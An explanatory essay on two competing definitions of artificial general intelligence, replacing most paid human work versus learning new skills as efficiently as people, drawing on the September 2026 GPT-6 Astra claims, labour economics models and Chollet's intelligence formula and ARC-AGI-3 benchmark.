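# Two Definitions of AGI: Replacing Human Labour and Learning from Few Examples

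## Two meanings of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-like breadth of ability, unlike programs that do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. Several of the largest AI companies describe it as their goal. Researchers and companies have never agreed on what would count as reaching it, but two definitions now dominate the debate. One defines AGI as a system that can replace people at most paid work, and the other as a system that can learn new skills from as little experience as a person needs. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so a claim that AGI exists is unclear unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

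### The claims of September 2026

Two such announcements came within a week of each other. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He did not say which definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission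 concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a commercial stake in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more to come. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

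A few days later, the AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, reviewed both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society said neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Researchers have no generally accepted test that either could have cited.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", though he described his verdict as very tentative. He pointed to ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them. The AGI Society notes that the two men had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the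 "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the same list in reply to Huang.

More surprisingly, the ARC Prize Foundation also declined to call Astra AGI, though it had just published some of the best evidence in Astra's favour. The foundation builds tests of how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. On its newest, a set of games that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than a typical human player on nearly every level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a major milestone but states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation had warned when it released them that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

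Marcus and the foundation made slightly different objections. Marcus doubted that Astra could cope with messy work. The foundation had seen Astra learn quickly, but only on a small range of tidy problems.

### Two definitions, one ancestor

For years, OpenAI's charter, its public statement of mission, has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, cited this definition alongside Brockman's claim. The charter's wording is the best-known form of the labour-substitution definition, which says that AGI is AI that can do most (or all) economically valuable work at least as well as people.

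ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability of a system to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Efficiency here concerns experience more than money or electricity, so an AGI is an AI that can acquire any skill a person can from about as little experience as a person needs. This is the sample-efficiency definition, after the usual term for how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

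An employer may face the same distinction when choosing between two applicants. One has twenty years' experience and does the job well, but she took a decade to get good at it and would be slow to learn anything else. The other has never done the job but would learn it by the end of the month. They have different strengths, and an employer might reasonably want either.

The ambition behind both definitions is older than the term. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". "Artificial general intelligence" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat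 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the new name was an attempt to return to the original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the name as a slight on researchers with more modest aims. She pointed out that some of the supposedly narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the whole field.

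Early enthusiasts used the term to mean generality of a human kind. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes an influential early book that contrasted AGI with "narrow AI" and described it as solving general problems "in a non-domain-restricted way", as people do. According to Fortune (2025), Peter Voss and others in the group that adopted the name meant a machine that could learn, and then reliably perform, "any cognitive task that a competent human can". Their wording combines the two present definitions, one based on learning and the other on performance. They seem to have seen no need to choose between the two, perhaps because people were the only known example of general ability, and people acquire it by learning.

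The performance half then narrowed in stages. Minsky's machine was supposed to be able to grease a car. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while computers became very good at mathematics. Roboticists call this pattern, in which what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa, Moravec's paradox. Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions of AGI therefore lost their connection with the physical world, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further step, from everything a person could do at a computer to most of the "economically valuable" part of it, such as writing code or accurate prose. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "economically valuable" but doesn't mention computers, so people who apply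 the definition only to desk work have narrowed it themselves.

The idea that AGI means learning from few examples survived mainly among researchers who build tests. François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, released the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could learn skills that its training had not covered.

Some people accept neither definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that a system's generality is separate from its level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived several years ago, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that Musser discusses in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether.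 "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, because different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly, and Gopnik thinks these traits are linked. Her example is a problem for anyone who expects a single machine to be best at everything, but it has little bearing on the two definitions, because one can ask how much paid work a system can do, or how fast it learns, without assuming that a single faculty explains the answer.

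### How a model comes to know things

Both definitions depend on what AI systems can learn and when they learn it. A current model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These numbers store whatever the model retains from its training. The model reads and writes text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Companies also charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 for every million tokens (about 750,000 words) that a customer sends to the model, and $50 for every million that the model writes.

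Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error is −log *p* (using natural logarithms). The error is close to zero when *p* is near 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training software then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly. After trillions of tokens the network predicts text very well, and to do that it almost certainly has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. For example, a network that has learned some chemistry can predict the last line of a worked problem in a chemistry textbook much more easily. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that predicting the next word seems like a narrow task, but doing it well takes grammar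 and considerable knowledge of the world.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely. OpenAI says Astra resulted from work on both stages and on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend.

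A model's parameters are normally fixed by the time a customer uses it, but it can still learn a task from the customer's input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose an insurance office sorts its claims by a private coding scheme that appears nowhere on the internet. A clerk pastes in six coded claims and a seventh without a code, and the model infers the scheme and supplies the missing code. Its parameters do not change, so the clerk will have to paste the examples in again in a new session.

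Developers partly make up for this by having models keep notes. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding tool lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work once a job outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Notes help, but someone who has coded claims for a year has more than a good set of notes. That person has done what is called continual learning, which for an AI system means lasting learning from experience after it has been put to use.

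### Few examples in training, or few in use

The model learned the insurance codes from six examples, after pretraining on several trillion tokens. "Learning from few examples" can refer to the six alone or to the six plus the pretraining data, and both counts are fair. Many arguments about whether AI learns efficiently are between people who count differently.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet. It would have read far less than a person and would learn better. While Bach is concerned with training, ARC Prize measures the experience a system needs in use. Its measure, action efficiency, is how few moves a player needs, compared with people, to learn and finish an unfamiliar game. The count starts when the player first meets the game and excludes anything a model read beforehand.

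This is fairer than it may sound, because an adult who starts an unfamiliar game has had decades of looking at things, moving them about and playing other games, on top of whatever evolution built in. The knowledge and assumptions that a learner has before it meets a new task are usually called priors. A count of experience in use compares two learners who already have their priors. It leaves out what it took to acquire them, which for a language model was a great deal.

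Which count to prefer depends on what one wants to know. A firm that buys access to a model cares mostly about how efficiently it learns in use, since the developer has already trained it. Someone asking whether AI could master a trade with few written records also has to consider training, because a trillion tokens of data may not be available. The same model can learn inefficiently by Bach's count and very efficiently by the foundation's, and the phrase "as efficiently as a human can" does not by itself settle which count matters.

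### Four combinations

A system may meet both definitions, only one, or neither. Deep Blue met neither. A system that met both would resemble the machine Voss and his colleagues had in mind. It could take over most jobs and learn new kinds of jobs in about the time a new recruit takes.

A company with enough money might build a system that meets only the labour definition. It would collect millions of hours of recordings of accountants at work, do the same for paralegals, translators and every other large occupation, and train a system until it matched people at most of these jobs. The system would satisfy OpenAI's charter if it went on to outperform people. But it would need another few million hours of recordings to learn each new trade, while an apprentice would need a year or two, so it would not be AGI by the sample-efficiency definition.

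A machine could meet the learning definition without meeting the labour definition, much as a bright ten-year-old can learn almost anything but is not yet qualified for most jobs. It might be able to acquire any skill as quickly as a person but have acquired few so far, or it might lack the hands that a large share of paid work still requires. A machine that met one definition might not take long to meet the other. Somebody could teach the fast learner more skills, and a machine that could do most jobs, including that of an AI researcher, might not remain a slow learner for long.

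The remaining questions are which definition is easier to meet and how far off each one is. Estimating how far off they are takes separate evidence for each, because playing an unfamiliar game well doesn't reliably show that a system can finish a client's project, and finishing the project doesn't show how much practice the system needed first.

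## Defining AGI by the work it can replace

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do predates OpenAI by a decade. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage and Nilsson's sample of occupations from an American job bank, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He would ask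 them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

No single person can do all of those things, though humanity as a whole does. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, favours Nilsson's test and suggests running it as a set of vocational exams, one for each important job. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no human could pass many of them. A machine that passed them all would match the whole workforce, which is a much higher standard than matching one worker.

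OpenAI adopted its own version in its charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that April. Nilsson would have accepted adequate work, whereas the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people, though only at "most" economically valuable work. OpenAI did not explain how to measure "most". If a surgeon earns as much as eight cleaners, the surgeon's job counts the same as one cleaner's when measured by number of workers, but eight times as much when measured by wages. OpenAI also did not explain whether the systems must outperform average workers or the best ones. Its wording has since varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work, and the principles that Altman published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI,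 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Surveys of AI researchers need precise wording, because answers can't be compared if respondents have different events in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) used two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked when AI could automate 90% and then 99% of the tasks that people "are currently paid to do".

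Two other versions deliberately avoid the term AGI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky avoided what he called its unnecessary baggage by defining PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Few people work in research, so PASTA could exist while AI still could not do most jobs. Karnofsky chose this definition because he thought automating research alone would be enough to transform the world.

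Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers an "economic Turing test", which he credits to someone else. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he describes an employer who takes on an agent for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that role. Mann would repeat the test across a basket of jobs, weighted by money, and consider AI transformative once machines passed in about 50% of the basket, though he said the exact threshold didn't matter much.

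### Which work, and in what units

Nilsson's sample clearly included manual work, and the charter does not exclude it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an argument that bodily skill has no place in a definition of general intelligence, because Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. That may be right about intelligence, but manual work, such as cleaning hotel rooms, is a large part of what employers pay for. Anyone who defines AGI by work but leaves out manual work should acknowledge the omission.

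Mann's test includes the restriction, perhaps by accident, because it depends on the employer not knowing whether the agent is a machine. That is possible for remote bookkeeping but hardly for washing dishes.

Researchers give very different forecasts when asked about tasks and about whole jobs. Those whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected the full automation of occupations more than sixty years after machines could do every task, and two earlier surveys in the series had found a similar gap. A job seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know the cause. People who answered the occupations question had first considered four jobs, among them surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through these examples may have made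 them more cautious. Grace and colleagues also suggest that the word "occupation" made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing staff.

The answers about which jobs would be automated last are some evidence against the physical explanation. Computing and mathematics got the most answers, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Management was also in the top five, but cleaning, building and repair were not. It seems more likely that respondents thought a job involves more than its listed tasks, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that yesterday's work was wrong. One could call these tasks too, which would make the two definitions the same, but tests of separate tasks rarely include them. Mistakes also add up over a long piece of work. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, with nobody to correct it, completes all twenty without a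 mistake only about 36% of the time.

### Able to do the work, or already doing it

Nilsson first asked for programs that could perform people's jobs, then clarified that it was enough to show machines could do the jobs, even if nobody had automated them. As MIRI notes, part of his reason was that many existing jobs would probably disappear, as making buggy whips had. Grace and colleagues likewise told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

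Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could do from the share it is actually used for. The first is 1 − e^(−β*A*), where *A* is the level of AI capability and β is a positive constant. If β is 1, AI could do 63% of tasks at a capability of 1, 86% at 2 and 95% at 3, so each further gain adds less. Actual adoption lags behind this ceiling, and speeds up once the cost of replacing a unit of labour falls to the wage. Song also argues that profits eventually vanish, but this assumes that only human labour creates new value. Most economists would reject that assumption, but the gap between what machines can do and what firms use them for doesn't depend on it.

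If AGI were defined by adoption, a law that barred machines from practising medicine could postpone it without making the machines any less capable. A definition based on feasibility avoids this problem, but feasibility is harder to observe because a demonstration may leave out much of what makes a job hard. Mann's trial period is a sensible compromise. The machine has to do the work under real conditions for long enough to make mistakes, but the test doesn't require the whole economy to reorganise, which Mann expects to be slow because institutions are "sticky".

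The definitions also differ on cost. An AI that could do everything an accountant does, but used $500 of computing an hour, might well count towards OpenAI's definition, which doesn't mention price. It would fail the survey definitions, which require machines to be cheaper than people. Whether a machine is cheaper can depend on local wages, since a system that cost $30 an hour would be cheaper than an accountant in Zurich but more expensive than one in Dhaka.

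The price should also include the people who check the machine's work. A lawyer might need ten hours to draft a contract. If a model drafts it for almost nothing but the lawyer then needs eight hours to check it, the model has done all of the drafting but saved only a fifth of the lawyer's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will be the general pattern because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In their theory, verification rather than intelligence limits growth. The words "unaided" in the survey and "highly autonomous" in the charter exclude heavy supervision. But human employees get checked too, and neither OpenAI nor Grace and colleagues specify how much checking is too much.

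### Farm machinery and scarce hands

More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that agriculture's share of workers in the United States fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of automated machinery and other new technology. Farm machinery can outperform people at most of the work done in pre-industrial England, but nobody considers it AGI.

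The definition can exclude farm machinery by counting work as it stands after the economy has adjusted. Displaced farm workers, or their children, moved into factories and offices, and farm machinery now accounts for a small part of what the economy produces. On this reading, AI does most economically valuable work only if it still does more than half of that work, by value, after people have moved into the remaining jobs. People's pay would then make up well under half of national income.

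This solves the farm case but creates another problem. Suppose AI does all computer work for almost nothing, while robots remain clumsy. Software, legal advice and bookkeeping become very cheap, so people spend their money on nursing, plumbing and cooking, which still need human hands. Measured by value after the adjustment, AI would do only a small share of the economy's work, even though it had replaced every office worker in the world. The farm figures are misleading in the same way. Someone in 1800 who learned how little of the modern economy consists of farm machinery might conclude that the machinery had hardly mattered.

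A defender of the adjusted measure could answer that people in the world of scarce hands would not say they had AGI, because they would see that machines could not do most of the work that people did. The defender could add that a test based on today's jobs is too easy to pass, because ordinary software might take over half of those jobs over fifty years without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

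Both answers have some merit, but a fixed list of jobs is better for finding out what a machine can do. The list needs a date, so that it doesn't change as machines improve, and the definition must require a machine to work across many occupations. Farm machinery took over one enormous occupation but was useless in nearly all the others. A system that could do most of the work in most occupations on a list from 2025 would have the required breadth, whatever people were earning by then.

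### Substitutes and complements

A machine substitutes for a worker when it does a task in the worker's place, and complements the worker when it makes their other tasks more valuable. Often it does both. A spreadsheet does an accountant's sums, and the accountant's advice is worth more because the figures behind it are better and come sooner. Autor argues that people who look only at the jobs lost miss how machines raise the value of the tasks that only workers can supply.

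The size of the effect depends on how tasks combine. In an economy with a single product that requires a hundred tasks, a hundred workers doing one task each might together make one unit a day. If machines then take over ninety of the tasks at no cost, and all hundred workers move to the remaining ten, each of those tasks has ten workers.

Suppose first that the tasks combine in fixed proportions, as the parts of a car do. Each unit of the product needs every task done once, and extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage in another. Output is then the smallest of the hundred amounts, min(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀₀), where *xᵢ* is the amount of task *i* done in a day. With ten people on each human task, the economy makes ten units a day instead of one. The machines' work is free, so nobody earns anything from it. The workers therefore receive all the income, and their wages are ten times as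 high after AI has automated 90% of the tasks.

Now suppose that each task always takes 1% of spending, because buyers use proportionately more of a task when its price falls. Output is *x*₁^0.01 × … × *x*₁₀₀^0.01. Free and unlimited machine work would make this infinite, so suppose also that the machines supply a hundred units of each automated task and their owners charge as much as buyers will pay. The owners then receive the 90% of spending that goes to the ninety automated tasks, and labour's share of income falls from 100% to 10%. Output is 100^0.9 × 10^0.1, or about 79 units. A tenth of that is 7.9, so the workers are still nearly eight times as well off as before, though the owners are far richer.

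Real economies mix the two patterns. Food is fairly close to the first pattern, because people do not eat ten times as much when food becomes ten times cheaper, so farming's share of spending shrank. Both examples also assume that every displaced worker can do one of the ten remaining tasks. A 55-year-old translator may be unable to become an electrician, and could end up much worse off even while average wages rose.

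This makes any threshold stated in money unstable. Measured by the wages people earned before automation, AI does 90% of the work in both economies and easily passes a 50% test. Measured by the income that goes to machines afterwards, AI with the same abilities scores 90% in the second economy and zero in the first. Mann compared his basket of jobs to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and it is similarly difficult to decide when to update it. If someone reweighted it by current pay in the first economy, the automated jobs would drop out because nobody earned anything from them, leaving only the ten jobs that AI could not do. Mann's threshold makes sense if the weights come from a stated year before automation.

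Workers might also do very well when machines can do 90% of tasks, yet receive almost none of the income when machines can do all of them. In the fixed-proportions economy, workers did well because everything else depended on ten tasks that only they could perform, and they lose that advantage if machines learn those ten as well. Restrepo (2025) works out this case, defining AGI as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to reproduce that person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. The last few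 per cent of tasks may take a long time to automate. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast put the automation of 99% of tasks twice as far away as the automation of 90%.

### One system or many

The charter refers to "systems", in the plural, and Karnofsky states that PASTA could be one system or a collection. He imagined separate AIs writing papers, criticising designs and judging results, with "manager" AIs allocating the work. MIRI would not call every collection general. It describes a "Kludge AI", which bundles the best narrow programs but cannot transfer what it learns from one field to another. Under a definition based on work, however, a kludge that covered enough jobs would qualify, and an employer would have little reason to care how many programs it contained.

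Employers do care whether the parts work well together. The hundred-task economy has no firms, managers or meetings. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that most discussions of AGI leave these out. They start by asking why the wider economy looks almost unchanged when the capabilities of AI agents have grown exponentially. Part of the explanation, as Imas put it in a summary of 5 November 2026, is that "the solo AI agent is the wrong economic object". Firms compete as organisations, so an agent's effect depends on how well it fits into one.

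Imas and his colleagues therefore distinguish two thresholds: competence at individual work, such as coding or mathematics, and the ability of agents to coordinate. Ten excellent programmers or agents who keep overwriting one another's files may produce less than three who communicate. Coordination also limits the size of companies. The economist Ronald Coase theorised that a firm grows until organising one more activity inside it costs more than buying the same thing on the market. Imas argues that agents that coordinate well enough could remove this limit and lead to a very different economy. He expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets, so wages may be a better early sign of AGI than mass lay-offs.

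The argument is theoretical, and it is hard to check for now because, as Imas notes, most benchmarks don't measure coordination. But it suggests that the employment test has a weakness, since machines might pass the vocational exam for every job in a company and still be unable to run the company together. Conversely, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, in which case a test of single models would miss it.

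### Market value and minds

Definitions based on economic value may seem irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent, because market value is not a property of a mind. A chess grandmaster may earn less than a dentist. By most measures, a parent who looks after a child at home does no "economically valuable" work, while a nanny who does the same for wages does. An unchanged AI system could meet the survey definitions one year and fail them the next because wages had fallen.

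One reply defines AGI without reference to the mind. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, because she considers both outdated concepts that refer to nothing real. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* largely accepts this as a point about science but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, yet people know what one is, and it transformed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did. AGI would likewise be a machine that covers enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring somebody. *Beyond the Turing Test* similarly proposes that the key question is now whether AI can "hold down a job" rather than whether it can think.

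This reply is sound but limited. Governments planning for unemployment and people choosing a career need to know what work machines can take over, not a theory of intelligence. But the hundred-task example shows that even a precise answer would not tell them what happens to wages, because wages also depend on how tasks combine and who owns the machines. The reply also does not help someone who cites the charter's definition as evidence that a machine has a mind like ours, because a definition based on work can't support that conclusion.

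*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when its arrival can be announced, which can move company valuations and trigger regulation. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks under different families of definitions. The claim was left undecided under the economic definitions, because test scores alone do not show that machines can replace labour. OpenAI wrote its own definition and stands to gain from meeting it, but much of the missing evidence would have to come from other people's hiring decisions, which are harder for a developer to influence than scores on a test it can train for.

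## Defining AGI by how efficiently it learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks anyone interested in intelligence should ask how a machine acquired its skills, even though an employer using the machine has little reason to. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is an output of intelligence and that AI researchers have long mistaken one for the other. The mistake does little harm when judging people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program, however, may have acquired its skill by a method that works only for chess.

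Chollet describes two ways a developer can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent. The first is to build in knowledge. An engineer can solve an IQ puzzle and write the solution as a program that gets the puzzle right every time, but the program only records the engineer's solution and isn't itself intelligent. The second is to supply more data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game with good responses, and handles each new situation by using the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples, even this crude method could master any video game, but it could handle almost no situations unlike its stored examples.

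He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. His example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills across a range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it then had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

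### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ *v* × *s* × *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *P* is priors, *E* is experience, *G* is generalisation difficulty, *s* is the skill level the learner must reach, and *v* is the value someone places on reaching it. The average covers every task in a chosen scope. The full version also accounts for the different courses of training a learner might have, so a learner that reaches the required skill only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

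Chollet measures *P*, *E* and *G* against the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. *P* is the share of that program that the learner's starting knowledge supplies. *E* is the relevant new information that the learner gets from training, which excludes noise and anything it already knows. *G* is the share of the program still missing from the learner's starting knowledge combined with the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

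To handle new cases, a learner may need to keep information that past examples did not require. In an example from Chollet's paper, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that points above zero are "true". The rule fails on a third point, at −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A learner that had kept the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although its program would have been longer.

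To see how the formula separates learners of equal skill, suppose that the shortest program for playing a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and that *v* and *s* are both 1. A fast learner and a slow learner both start with 200 of those bits. Their lessons contain another 300, and they must work out the remaining 500 themselves. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time. The slow learner forgets most of each lesson and has to hear it again. The forgotten information counts as new each time, so the slow learner has received 1,300 bits by the time it plays as well as the fast one. A third player is a program whose developer built in 900 of the 1,000 bits.

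| Player | *P* | *E* | *G* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Preloaded program | 0.9 | 0 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.11 |

All three play the game equally well, so they would be equally useful to a card club. The preloaded program needed no lessons, but it scores worst because it had so little left to learn.

Chollet acknowledges that the values *v* are a subjective choice. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives high values to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. If the values were set by wages, the formula would measure how efficiently a machine learns paid work, not how much paid work it can do.

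### From a scale to a threshold

Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, and no score in the formula marks the start of AGI. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts a similar definition, also describes a scale of generality.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, treats AGI as more than "a set of static capabilities". Under its definition, a system must match people both in what it can learn and in how efficiently it learns. This is stricter than the formula in one respect, because the formula's average allows brilliance at some tasks to make up for failure at others. A machine that learned languages in a weekend but could never learn to plan a journey might have a high average, but it could not acquire "any skill a human can".

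The wording leaves open which humans to compare against. For its games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. That seems reasonable for games that nobody has seen before. For surgery, the comparison group would presumably have to be people who manage to become surgeons. The foundation has not specified a reference group for every skill.

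### Efficiency in data, computing and money

Chollet's formula covers only efficiency in the use of information. He lists other kinds that could be added, including efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk. A system can be very efficient in one of these ways and very inefficient in another. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the typical person on ARC Prize's games. Testing it at that setting cost about $17,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses, mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity.

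Astra therefore used experience more efficiently than people did, but used money and energy far less efficiently. A developer can often trade one for the other, because a model that thinks longer before each move may need fewer moves. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what is scarce. A mistake can kill an apprentice electrician, so extra thought before touching a wire is almost always worthwhile. In a computer game that restarts instantly, trying more moves may cost less than thinking longer about each one.

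*ARC-AGI-3* calls its use of action efficiency an "opinionated" choice. The foundation argues that fewer moves usually mean less data and less exposure to danger, and that moves can be counted for both people and machines. But counting moves leaves out the amount of computing used, as Astra's bill shows.

### What counts as a sample

Researchers count tokens for a language model, moves for a game player and demonstrations for a robot, and there is no fixed way to convert one unit into another. One frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can carry up to 16,384 bits, as much as about a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 65,000, but in practice it carries much less because neighbouring cells tend to match. A demonstration also includes what somebody else has already found out. A person who watches a friend walk through a maze avoids the dead ends, so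 one demonstration may be worth hundreds of moves.

Replayed memories are harder to classify. Under Chollet's formula they should add nothing to a learner's experience, because whatever a learner has stored is already part of it. If the slow card player recorded every lesson and studied the recordings at night, its experience would fall from 1,300 bits to 300 and its score would match the fast learner's, even though it still needed to go over everything many times. The formula measures how much information a learner needs from outside, but doesn't count how hard the learner has to study it.

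Imagined practice raises the same issue on a much larger scale. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing about 40 million games against itself. A person playing five games a day would need about 22,000 years to play that many. AI researchers disagree about whether these games should count as experience. If they do, AlphaZero's learning looks extremely inefficient.

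One side points out that AlphaZero played all of these games against itself, starting from rules that a person could pick up from a few games. On this view the games count as thinking, and AlphaZero needed almost no experience of the world. If people can't learn as much by practising in their imagination, that is a weakness of people. The other side replies that the 40 million games are one of the most important facts about how AlphaZero learns, wherever they took place. Counting them as thinking may be useful to an engineer who has plenty of computing power and little data, but it is little help in judging whether the program learns as a person does.

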